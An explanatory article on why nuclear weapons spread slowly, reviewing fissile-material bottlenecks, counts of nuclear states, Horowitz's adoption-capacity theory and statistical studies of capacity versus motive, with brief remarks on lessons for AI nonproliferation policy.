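# Why nuclear weapons spread slowly: adoption capacity, security demand and the lessons for AI

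## What does a nuclear weapon require, and how many states have built one?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The United States built the first bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Eight more states have since built them, and one of these, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Dozens of others had the industry and the scientists to try. Political scientists and historians have argued for decades about why so few did and why many that started later stopped. People who work on AI policy now follow this debate too, because proposals to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading often rely on the nuclear precedent.

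### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosive gets its energy from a chain reaction in which the nucleus of a heavy atom splits and releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. Very few materials can sustain that reaction fast enough for a weapon. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, usually called fissile materials, and neither can be mined in usable form.

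Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two forms behave alike chemically, so plants separate them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating the same step many times, usually in long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons material typically has about 90 percent. A plant built for reactor fuel can in principle also make weapons material, so an enrichment plant worries its owner's neighbours whatever its stated purpose.

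Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. The chemistry is more conventional than enrichment, but used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding. Military and civilian uses also overlap here, and the military use came first. The world's first reactor was a step in the American bomb project, as Baracca (2012) recounts in *The Global Diffusion of Nuclear Technology*, and for many years after the war governments built only military reactors. States have taken different routes to the bomb. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025), in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, look for the reasons in national case histories, including factors such as a state's access to uranium and how easily it could hide the work.

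Apart from fissile material, a nuclear weapon requires conventional explosives, electronics and precise metalwork. These are not trivial to produce, but many industrial economies have the skills, and the basic physics has been public since the 1940s. A plant for fissile material takes years to build and is hard to conceal, so inspectors, intelligence agencies and analysts who estimate secret arsenals concentrate on it. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, the yearbook chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that North Korea may have produced enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60.

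The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs, spent far more on making fissile material than on designing the weapons. It pursued the uranium and plutonium routes at once and cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. More than four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Later programmes could be much smaller, since their leaders at least knew that a bomb would work. South Africa built six bombs, and in 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, put the cost at under a billion rand, or a few hundred million dollars, though this government figure may well be low. Baracca puts the cost of the whole American system of warheads, launchers, warning networks and waste disposal at several trillion dollars.

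### From a device to an arsenal

Delivery and command usually come later, since a state without fissile material has nothing to deliver. The state must make the weapon small and rugged enough for an aircraft or a missile to carry. It must also decide who holds the weapons and who can order their use, and make sure the order would get through during an attack.

There can be a long gap between exploding a nuclear device and having a usable weapon. India exploded a device in 1974, yet Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date Indian possession only from 1988, when the country had components ready for quick assembly and dispersal to an air base. Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, thought that much of the writing on nonproliferation had neglected this gap. Kincade argued that building a prototype was getting easier while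 fielding a real force was getting harder, which might explain why fewer states tried. Counting only states with deployable forces gave six nuclear powers in 1995, compared with nine under a looser standard. Kincade's argument about difficulty has held up better than the optimism that accompanied it. Kincade believed that India and Pakistan had stopped at the threshold, but both tested weapons three years later.

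Even now, a stockpiled warhead may not be ready for use. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 4,000 of the 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. They also estimate that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea kept all of their warheads in storage.

### Exploring, pursuing, acquiring

The number of nuclear states depends on what is counted, and Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) gives the plainest definitions. A state explores nuclear weapons ("considers" in the dataset) when its leaders look into whether a weapon is possible and desirable, or build up nuclear capabilities without a dedicated weapons programme. It pursues them when it has an active programme to get weapons or to be able to build them at short notice. It has acquired them once it possesses a nuclear explosive that it can deliver.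 A test is neither necessary nor sufficient for acquisition, so the dataset counts Israel, which has no confirmed test.

Nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon without having done so, is separate from these stages, because a state can be latent with no interest in a bomb. It is also hard to measure. Jo and Gartzke give each country a point for each of seven assets: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, electronics and explosives specialists, nitric acid production and electricity. They give no point for an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, sets a much stricter test for what she calls a hedger, a state that deliberately stays close to a weapon. A hedger must have an enrichment and reprocessing facility, of at least pilot scale, that could readily produce material for a bomb.

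In 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, identified more than 40 countries capable of building nuclear weapons, according to Military Periscope's *Nuclear Weapons/Warheads*. That count makes most sense if it includes every country that could succeed after deciding to start and working for years, since far fewer could build a weapon in months.

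### The ten states that acquired weapons

The table's test years and warhead estimates come from Kristensen and Korda. Its programme dates come from Jo and Gartzke, as do the dates of first possession for states whose first weapon and first test did not coincide.

| State | Programme began | First test | First weapon, if not dated by the test | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | | 5,042 |
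| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1943 | 1949 | | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1941 | 1952 | | 225 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | | 370 |
| China | 1956 | 1964 | | 620 |
| Israel | 1955 | none confirmed | 1966 | 90 |
| India | 1964, again in 1972 | 1974 | 1988 | 190 |
| South Africa | 1971 | none confirmed | 1979 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1998 | 1987 | 170 |
| North Korea | 1982 | 2006 | | 60 |

The spread of nuclear weapons has slowed. If India's 1974 test counts as acquisition, as Gheorghe codes it, seven states acquired nuclear weapons in the first three decades and two more did by 1990. Since then, North Korea has acquired them and South Africa has given them up.

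*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017), the most careful chronicle of states' decisions about pursuing nuclear weapons, finds that 31 states at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Harvard's summary of the paper gives 17 programmes, but a summary on the website of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives 16.

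Other researchers reach different totals, mostly because they use different definitions. Jo and Gartzke list 21 states with programmes, including Sweden, whose programme they date from 1946 to 1969. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, places Sweden among the states that never got beyond exploring, but concedes that its work was much more advanced than Japan's. Jo and Gartzke leave out Australia, which took part in a British project but had none of its own, and Egypt, which never obtained the large reactors it needed for plutonium. The political scientist Ariel Levite counts Egypt as a state that tried and gave up, along with Canada, Norway, Switzerland and several more. Levite also counts Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as former nuclear states, because Soviet warheads remained on their soil after 1991. Our World in Data excludes all three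 on the grounds that they never had operational control of those warheads.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when a weapons programme began. Jo and Gartzke use the year the country's top leader authorized it, if that year is known. For states outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, they often have to use the year when nuclear activity visibly increased.

These coding choices matter for any theory of why programmes succeed or fail. On Bleek's count, ten of 17 programmes produced a weapon, a success rate of nearly 60 percent. If the same ten are counted against Jo and Gartzke's 21 programmes, the rate falls below half. More of Bleek's 31 states dropped out before seriously testing whether they could build a weapon than after, since 14 never launched a programme and seven launched one but fell short. That pattern holds reasonably well when the programmes are recoded.

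### What the forecasters expected

Few people expected the list to be this short. Asked about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, President John F. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, as quoted by Kincade, that he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of the existing four, and of fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India's device, and the tenth state did not join the list until 2006.

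Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts by American intelligence and outside experts and found that, like Kennedy's, they were on the whole far too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. The outside experts were the more pessimistic group. Forecasters also erred in the other direction, as when a report issued in August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. They did identify every state that eventually built a weapon, but they misjudged the timing and also named many states that never built one. Yusuf attributes part of the early error to the assumption that technology drove proliferation, so that a country able to build a bomb would presumably build one. China's test in 1964 undermined that view, because China was poor and the forecasters had been watching the rich industrial states.

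Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, also blames the metaphor of "proliferation", arguing that it led American experts to overemphasize some parts of the nuclear record and overlook others. That may be right, but a failed forecast is weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. Governments that feared a world with twenty nuclear powers did a good deal to prevent it, which may be why some of the forecasts failed.

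### The rival explanations

Montgomery borrows a question from the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who asked why so few states have nuclear weapons when the number able to build them keeps growing. Even Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of the view that more nuclear states might make the world safer, called the spread of nuclear weapons "glacial".

Gheorghe points out that a state must want a nuclear weapon and must have the material, technology and expertise to build it. Supply-side theories emphasize ability, which political scientists also call opportunity. On this view, most states could not build a bomb, or could not do so at an acceptable cost. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is a supply-side theory that emphasizes money and organization. Demand-side theories emphasize what states want, or willingness. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*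 (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) sorts the motives that researchers have proposed into security threats, the outlook of leaders and nations, and domestic politics. For instance, Israel faced larger Arab armies, and India turned towards weapons after China's test. A state without such pressures may see little point in a bomb.

Other states may also have prevented countries from building nuclear weapons. Brewer and colleagues, writing for two Washington think tanks, give much of the credit to barriers that the United States built with its partners. One is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Every other party renounces the weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to work towards disarmament. The IAEA checks compliance through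 safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material. Budjeryn (2016), in *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, counts 190 member states and few violations, but leaves open whether the treaty causes restraint or records decisions that governments had already made for other reasons. Another barrier is the security guarantee, often called the nuclear umbrella, in which a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally that has no such weapons. States caught building a bomb also face sanctions.

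This last explanation overlaps with the other two, and treating it as a separate rival causes much confusion. Export controls and air strikes limit supply by making the bomb harder to build. Security guarantees reduce demand by making the bomb less necessary, and the threat of sanctions reduces it by attaching a penalty to seeking one. States that never started a program are the hardest to classify. A government that expects its engineers to fail, or its ally to abandon it over the program, may decide that it does not want a bomb. The archives will then show a lack of interest, even though the cause was a lack of means or a fear of punishment.

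## What does adoption-capacity theory say about the spread of nuclear weapons?

Michael Horowitz built adoption-capacity theory to explain how major new ways of fighting spread, and he tested it on four cases, including nuclear weapons. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can make the necessary changes in recruitment, training and operations. He calls the demand for money financial intensity and the ability to make those changes organizational capital. Most of his predictions about the bomb follow from how he rates it on these two scales.

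### How Horowitz measures money and organization

Horowitz defines an innovation as a major change in how armed forces fight, so a new machine alone doesn't count. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier but used it mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships. The innovation came when the American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield. An innovation starts to spread at what Horowitz calls its demonstration point, when the first user's actions show others roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other governments can then try to adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, join an alliance or stay neutral.

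Financial intensity depends mainly on unit cost, according to *Book Review*, a detailed critique of the theory in the *Yale Review of International Studies*. It also depends on whether civilians want the technology, because commercial demand helps to pay for it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, contrasts railways with stealth technology. Commercial demand for fast shipping spread dense rail networks around the world, so it was hard for any one country to keep a military lead in railways. Stealth technology has only military uses and has spread slowly. AI's financial intensity could be high or low. Training an advanced system takes expensive computing hardware, but the finished algorithm is software, which spreads more easily.

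Organizational capital is harder to observe, so Horowitz uses three indicators. The first is how broadly a force defines its main task, which he judges from its internal documents. The US Marines, for example, define theirs more broadly than the US Army does. The second is the share of its budget spent on experimentation. The third is its age, counted from the most recent regime change or defeat in a major war, because he assumes older organizations are more rigid.

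Horowitz rates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by how much its first user had. This is an odd measure, since a flexible military might invent something that a rigid one could easily copy. The Yale reviewer also doubts the age indicator, because an old organization may have survived by adapting well. The reviewer's more serious complaint is that Horowitz never fully defines organizational capital, so an analyst can too easily infer from a military's success that it had enough.

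### Who adopts, and who gains

A state can adopt an innovation if it has more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires. High financial or organizational requirements slow the spread, but the two favour different states. In an interview with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published as *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), Horowitz said that expensive innovations tend to help the rich get richer. Innovations that require a lot of reorganization can hurt the leading powers, because the routines that made them good at the old way of fighting make it harder to adopt the new one.

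Suicide bombing is his example of an innovation that is cheap but hard for organizations to adopt. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, did not. The table shows what the theory implies for each combination of financial and organizational demands. The book's remaining case, the battleship, makes moderate demands of both kinds.

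| Money needed | Reorganization needed | Horowitz's case | Expected spread | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Aircraft carriers | Very slow, with a long lead for the first user | Rich states that can also reorganize |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Slow, limited mainly by cost | States that are already powerful |
| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Slow among established organizations | Younger and more flexible groups |
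| Low | Low | None | Fast, with a short lead for the first user | Weaker states, at the expense of the leading powers |

### Why nuclear weapons count as costly but easy to absorb

Horowitz rates the organizational demands of nuclear weapons as low because even a crude one is enormously destructive. An unskilled navy wastes most of a carrier's value, but an unskilled air force with one working bomb is still dangerous. In *How Surprising Is North Korea's Nuclear Success?*, Horowitz (2017) gives the example of HMS Furious, a British aircraft carrier of 1917. A state that spent forty years building its equal would end up with a floating target, whereas a state that spent that time reproducing the nuclear weapons of the 1940s would change the military balance in its region.

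The low organizational rating fits a handful of bombs better than a full arsenal, because much of the gap that Kincade saw between a prototype and a deployable force is organizational work. The rating also covers only the armed forces. Somebody has to manage the scientists and engineers who produce the fissile material, and Jacques Hymans blames bad management for the failure of many programmes. The theory's two variables, money and military reform, do not obviously account for that kind of competence.

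The high cost rating looks right for the early decades. Albert Chavez's review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* quotes Horowitz as calling the financial intensity of nuclear weapons "enormous" and a constraint on their spread from the beginning. Horowitz adds that the weapons have no civilian version that a state could easily adapt. This is true of the warhead but much less true of fissile material, the most expensive part, which civilian plants can also produce. By Horowitz's test, the bomb should therefore be cheaper for a country like Japan, which has built enrichment and reprocessing plants for its power industry, than for a country with no nuclear industry.

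Horowitz also expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, so that more states can afford a programme. States can also spread the spending over decades, because nuclear knowledge, equipment and infrastructure can accumulate for that long without becoming obsolete, whereas a half-finished battleship loses value as rival navies launch better ones. Horowitz describes this as an advantage for late movers, and North Korea built its arsenal in roughly this way.

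Falling costs and payment by instalments make price much less of a barrier. Even if South Africa's bombs cost several times the official figure, dozens of countries could have paid that much over ten or twenty years. Horowitz reconciles this with his emphasis on cost by distinguishing between periods. Chavez quotes him as writing that nuclear weapons "traditionally widened the gap" between the major powers and everyone else, and that falling costs later allowed more states to acquire them. The order of acquisition fits that account fairly well. The first five states to get the bomb now hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and none of the next five was a great power when it began its weapons program.

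The chapter's last main argument is that many states that could have built a bomb chose instead to "bandwagon", or side with the stronger power, in this case the United States. They avoided the expense of a weapons programme but accepted the obligations of an alliance. Horowitz gives the general rule in his doctoral dissertation: as the unit cost of an innovation rises and its commercial uses shrink, fewer states adopt it, and alternatives such as alliances become more attractive.

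### The survival model

Horowitz also tested the nuclear argument statistically, in an appendix called *Nuclear Diffusion Survival Model*. Survival models come from medicine, where they are used to study how long patients live. Applied to proliferation, such a model estimates how a country's characteristics raise or lower its chance of getting the bomb at any given moment. It makes better use of the record than a simple comparison of nuclear and non-nuclear states because it accounts for when each state got the bomb and for every year in which a country went without one.

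Horowitz later said the model showed that industrial capacity was critical to success. A supply-side theory depends on that result, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, so one or two unusual cases can change the estimates substantially. Horowitz warns that researchers risk drawing broad conclusions from too few serious attempts. States with high industrial capacity also tend to have other characteristics that might make them want a bomb, such as great-power rivals and global ambitions.

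Any model of whether states acquire the bomb also combines two steps, deciding to try and then succeeding, and industrial capacity could matter at either. If industrial states are simply more likely to try, industry will still predict acquisition, even if it makes little difference to whether a programme works. Other researchers have tried to separate the two steps statistically.

By 2017 the analyst Joshua Pollack had pointed out that a country's gross domestic product does not determine whether it gets the bomb. Horowitz acknowledged that his book had highlighted the same data without following the argument to its conclusion, because he had concentrated on the technical hurdles. He also had not expected North Korea to succeed. But national income is not the same as industrial capacity. China was poor in 1964 but could still put engineers and factories to work on a bomb. So the finding about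 industrial capacity may hold even if national wealth turns out to matter little.

### Was the bomb too costly, or not wanted?

Japan has the money and engineers to build a nuclear weapon, and the United States has promised to defend it. In Horowitz's theory, Japan abstains because a bomb is expensive and the alliance is a cheaper way to be safe. A security theorist would say that the alliance removed the danger that might have made Japan want a bomb. Both accounts predict that Japan would not build one, so its restraint alone gives no reason to prefer either.

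A bomb would give an ally some security beyond what its alliance already provides. It would also be a greater burden than the alliance, even after counting the bases, troops and freedom of action that the ally gives up. The government should build if it values the extra security more than it minds the extra burden. If it does not build, an observer can conclude only that the extra burden outweighed the extra security. The burden may have been very large, or the extra security may have been close to zero.

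Allies that did build nuclear weapons are just as ambiguous. France tested a bomb in 1960 while it was an American ally. This could be explained by Horowitz's view, because France could afford the bomb, or by a security theory, because France doubted America's promise to defend it.

In his book, Horowitz describes alliances as an alternative that states choose because adopting nuclear weapons costs so much. In his 2017 article, he describes the security guarantees in those alliances as one of the inducements that nuclear powers offer to make the weapons less attractive, and he gives Japan as his example. Both can be true, since a guarantee can reassure an ally and also save it money. But a researcher who wants to know how much cost mattered cannot assume that every protected state that went without nuclear weapons did so because of cost.

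Horowitz argues that security explanations are often circular, because threats are hard to observe and analysts end up inferring the threat from the decision to adopt. Cost explanations are circular in the same way when an analyst infers that a bomb was too expensive for a state from the fact that the state did not build one.

This problem can be avoided by measuring protection and cost separately, before looking at what the state did. Monteiro and Debs (2014) measure the security side this way in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*. They rate each potential nuclear state on the threat it faced, its power relative to its adversaries and the protection it got from allies. They set general rules for who counts as an ally or an adversary, then apply them case by case to the period before the state got the bomb or gave up. They knew how each case ended, which may have influenced some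 judgements, but the published rules let others check those judgements.

With ratings like these, a researcher can hold one factor steady and watch the other. If cost holds allies back, some should start programmes as they get richer and the technology gets cheaper, even if their protection has not changed. If security is what matters, programmes should start when a guarantee weakens, even if the price of a bomb has not changed. Japan and West Germany fit the cost account poorly. Both became several times richer during the Cold War while American protection continued, and neither built a bomb. Their treaty commitments and the likely American reaction may also have restrained them, but these are not the kind of costs that Horowitz's theory measures.

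### What would count against the theory

Horowitz has never presented the theory as a full explanation of nuclear proliferation. Chavez reports that Horowitz accepts in the book's conclusion that strategic competition, domestic politics and international norms also matter. The Yale reviewer describes the theory as claiming that a state cannot adopt an innovation without the means, whatever its motives. This weaker claim is hard to dispute. The stronger claim, that money and organization largely determine how fast an innovation spreads and who gets it, can be tested against the historical record.

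If the cost of a bomb has fallen since 1945, for example, the theory implies that nuclear weapons should have spread faster in later decades, but they spread more slowly. Horowitz reasonably replies that treaties, export controls and sanctions made the bomb harder to get just as the technology was becoming easier, but this explanation relies little on the theory's own variables. His nuclear argument deliberately set those international barriers aside, and he wrote in 2017 that ordinary models of how military technology spreads would probably predict too much proliferation.

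As costs fall, richer states should also acquire nuclear weapons before poorer ones. Pakistan got the bomb but West Germany did not, which Horowitz can attribute to West Germany's alliance. Sweden, however, was rich and belonged to no alliance, but ended its programme decades before North Korea finished one. The theory lists neutrality among the possible responses to an innovation. But if a state can adopt, counter, ally or stay neutral, almost any behaviour will fit the theory unless it specifies in advance which response to expect at which cost.

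The states that tried and failed are a better test, since they plainly wanted a bomb. The failures of Iraq and Libya support Horowitz's distinction between wanting to adopt an innovation and being able to. They count against the argument, which the Yale reviewer imagines a demand-side theorist making, that any state that really wants an innovation will get it. But they fit Horowitz's emphasis on money less well, because both states had large oil revenues, while North Korea was much poorer and succeeded. Horowitz now thinks scholars were too deterministic in treating Iraq and Libya as proof that such countries could not succeed, when the two cases showed only that the odds were poor. He also says North Korea got around international restrictions better than other states did, a factor he had left out of his earlier analysis.

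The reviewer also argues that a state's ability to pay for nuclear weapons depends partly on how much it wants them. States typically spend between 1 and 10 percent of their national income on their armed forces, so two countries with equal economies could differ tenfold in what they can put into a weapons programme. That difference depends largely on how threatened their governments feel. A study that uses military budgets to measure capacity will therefore also pick up some of the demand for weapons.

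In Horowitz's theory, as the reviewer reads it, an innovation's demands affect whether states try to adopt it, and a state's own resources decide whether it succeeds. This leaves out governments that never start because they expect to fail. In statistics on programmes and weapons, they look the same as governments with no interest, but records of leaders' discussions sometimes show the difference. A cabinet that wanted the bomb, read its engineers' estimate and then dropped the idea would be good evidence for Horowitz's theory. If ministers rejected the bomb before anyone had estimated the cost, cost probably had little to do with their decision.

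## Do the statistics favour capacity or motive?

If states go without the bomb mainly because they can't build it, they should build one fairly soon after they become able to. Writers on proliferation call this idea the technological imperative, and Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, gave it its first statistical test. Meyer listed ten industrial and technical assets that a simple weapons programme would need and found that 34 countries had them in 1982, though only eight countries had built a nuclear device by then. Meyer concluded that political and military motives explained which countries had acquired the weapons, and that technology had not driven their spread.

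Horowitz can accept all of this, because a state may need industry and money to build a bomb and still not build one once it has them. But his theory implies that, among states facing similar threats, those with more money and industry should get further towards a bomb. Testing this requires a model that includes both capacity and motive.

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) used a new dataset that marks three stages: exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. Singh and Way used a hazard model, the same kind of survival model that Horowitz used. Researchers usually report the results as hazard ratios. If states with a dangerous rival have a hazard ratio of 2, they are twice as likely as other states to reach a stage at any given moment. Singh and Way also used multinomial logit, which estimates how a factor such as income shifts the odds that a country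 is in one category rather than another.

They found that proliferation was associated with higher economic development, a threatening environment, the lack of a great-power security guarantee and weak ties to the world economy. Of these, only development looks like a measure of capacity. A decade later, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, similarly summarised the research as showing that industrial capacity, intense rivalry and help from a more advanced nuclear state all raised the odds of acquiring weapons. Early statistical work therefore gave some support to both explanations. It was less clear whether industry helped countries to finish a bomb or only made them more likely to start.

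### Starting a programme and finishing it

Jo and Gartzke took up that question in a 2007 article. Their capability data cover 192 countries from 1938 to 2002 and contain 8,278 observations, each for one country in one year. They first estimated what made a country likely to have a weapons programme and then what made a programme likely to produce weapons.

They measured capacity in two ways. Technical capability is the sum of the seven assets in their index, so it runs from 0 to 7. Economic capacity is the average of a country's share of the world's energy and its share of the world's iron and steel. A country with 10 percent of the energy and 6 percent of the iron and steel would score 0.08.

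On the side of motive, their main measure is conventional threat. They divide the combined capabilities of a country's rivals by the country's own, add one and take the natural logarithm:

threat = ln(1 + rivals' capabilities ÷ own capabilities)

If a country's rivals together are as strong as it is, its threat score is 0.69; if they are nine times as strong, it is 2.30. The logarithm limits the influence of extreme cases, such as a tiny state with a giant rival. The threat score partly overlaps with the measure of economic capacity, because its capability figures come from a standard index that includes energy and steel. A country that builds steel mills therefore raises its economic capacity and lowers its threat score.

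In their results, technical capability was strongly associated with starting a programme but barely changed the chance that a programme would yield weapons. Economic capacity and conventional threat did affect that chance. A nuclear-armed ally made a country less likely to possess weapons but no less likely to start a programme.

Technical ability predicted which states tried to get nuclear weapons, and threat, which is a motive, predicted which of them succeeded. These results fit poorly with the view that motive decides who tries and ability decides who succeeds. One plausible reason for the link between threat and success is that a frightened government gives its programme more money and keeps it going through setbacks.

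Horowitz can take some comfort from economic capacity, since money is what he thinks nuclear weapons chiefly demand. That is thin support, though.

Only nine states in the data possess nuclear weapons, and five of them are the great powers of the time, which together accounted for much of the world's steel. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa completed their programmes with only small shares of it. The data end in 2002, four years before North Korea's first test, so North Korea is recorded as having a programme but no bomb. Its later success would count against economic capacity as an explanation.

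Technical ability made a country more likely to try to build nuclear weapons, but in 1982 most countries with that ability had no weapons programme. Meyer counted 34 capable countries for that year, and Jo and Gartzke list only 15 countries with a programme, so at least 19 of the 34 had none.

Perhaps technical capability stops mattering once a programme exists because governments with weak engineers see that they would fail and never start one. The countries with programmes would then all be fairly capable, and the small differences among them would predict little, just as height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player scores most. If so, capacity theory could still be right, because lack of capacity would have deterred the weaker countries before any programme began.

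Some of the link between capability and programmes may come from how Jo and Gartzke identified programmes, though nobody can tell how much without recoding the cases. For many secret programmes, they relied on a visible rise in nuclear activity, including buying reactors and building enrichment or reprocessing plants. They date the start of Iran's programme to 1974, for example, when the Shah's government founded an atomic energy organization and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. A country with a nuclear industry was therefore more likely to count as having a programme, and it also gained a point on the capability index if it had run a reactor for three years.

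The result on allies fits Taiwan and South Korea, which began weapons programmes under American protection and then stopped. Jo and Gartzke date Taiwan's programme from 1967 to 1976 and South Korea's from 1971 to 1975. But Gartzke and Kroenig report that Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, using better data on guarantees, later found that protected states were also less likely to explore or pursue weapons, so the claim that allies are just as ready to start may be wrong.

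### What the capability indices leave out

*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) shows a more basic weakness in the seven-part index, which is that it misjudges the capacity of individual countries. In 2001 Trinidad and Tobago scored five out of seven, lacking only uranium and reactor experience. North Korea scored four because, according to the index, it lacked chemical engineers, nitric acid production and explosives specialists, yet it had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later. South Africa also scored below seven, although it had built six bombs and still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

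These oddities come from the use of proxies. No yearbook lists how many explosives experts a country has, so Meyer, and later Jo and Gartzke, checked whether the country made or assembled motor vehicles and manufactured radios or televisions. Production of nitric or sulfuric acid is the proxy for chemical engineers. Such figures are easy to collect and describe an industrial economy quite well, but they are weak evidence of whether a country can produce fissile material.

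Richard Stoll extended Meyer's list to 1992 and made the problem worse by assuming that any country could buy uranium. The number of capable states rose to 48, but North Korea was still not among them. Jo and Gartzke report that their index correlates closely with Meyer's (0.987) and Stoll's (0.910). This agreement doesn't show that the indices are accurate, because all three rely on much the same proxies and would share the same mistakes.

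Sagan suspects that researchers have confused whether a country could eventually build a bomb entirely by itself with how soon it could have one if it decided today, which is called nuclear latency. Industrial statistics bear mostly on self-sufficiency, but every nuclear state got some help from abroad. Latency depends much more on reactors, enrichment and reprocessing.

Jo and Gartzke also tried to measure the spread of nuclear knowledge, using the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. Every country gets the same value in the same year, so the measure will pick up anything that changed steadily over the period, from decolonization to tighter export controls. Sagan is right that it contains no information about knowledge itself.

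*Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, started instead from access to fissile material. According to Sagan, it listed nine countries without nuclear weapons that had full access to such material and could build a bomb within a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. It listed fifteen more that had a reactor and would need about four years.

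Of the nine, only South Africa went on to build a bomb. Among the fifteen, Israel already had one by Jo and Gartzke's dating, and Pakistan got one in 1987. North Korea was on neither list. Being close to fissile material was a poor guide to who would acquire weapons, which favours motive. This evidence is imperfect, because Wohlstetter's warning helped bring about stricter controls, and some of the countries might have gone further without them.

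Ability looks more important in the record of particular technologies. Sagan reproduces figures from a 2005 report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Of 18 countries interested in centrifuge enrichment, seven had produced more than gram quantities of material, after an average of 14 years. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 had done so, after an average of ten years. Some of the others lost interest or gave in to pressure, so not all of them failed for technical reasons. But the long averages suggest that technical difficulty slowed many programmes at the step that the seven-part index omits.

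Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, addressed other faults in adding up points, which treats every asset, from an acid plant to a reactor, as equally informative and ignores errors in the data. They treated nuclear proficiency as a hidden trait and estimated it from many visible signs, as an examiner might infer a student's ability from questions of unequal difficulty, where solving a hard question reveals more than solving an easy one. The method also gives a margin of error for each estimate, which a simple sum cannot.

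This is a better way to combine indicators. But it cannot separate ability from desire if a government built the plants that show its proficiency because it wanted a bomb. In his 2011 review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan judged that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear programmes relate to the acquisition of weapons.

### Bell's reanalysis

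By the 2010s scholars had proposed more explanations of proliferation than there were nuclear states. Bell (2016) tested 31 variables from the statistical literature in *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*. Solingen and Malnight (2023) discuss his findings most fully in their reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*.

Bell began with extreme bounds analysis. A researcher studying whether rivalry drives proliferation has to decide which other variables to include in the model, such as income, alliances or type of government. Each choice gives a slightly different estimate, and a published article shows only a few of them. In extreme bounds analysis, the researcher runs the model with a great many combinations of these variables. If the effect of rivalry stays positive and distinguishable from zero in almost all of them, it is robust. If the effect often disappears,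 the published result may depend heavily on the author's choice of variables.

Cross-validation tests a model's predictions by setting some cases aside, fitting the model to the rest and then predicting the cases set aside. The test is needed because a model can fit known cases very well by picking up their chance features, and it will then predict new cases badly. Bell also used random forests, which repeatedly split the data into groups. They can detect when one factor's effect depends on another, for instance if rivalry mattered only in industrial countries.

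None of the 31 variables consistently explained or predicted proliferation. Some did reasonably well on the cases used to fit the model, but they predicted other cases poorly, and elaborate models did little better than an extremely simple one. Part of the reason is that proliferation is so rare. A forecaster who predicted every year that no new country would get the bomb would have been wrong at most nine times in Jo and Gartzke's 8,278 country-years, a record that is hard for any theory to beat.

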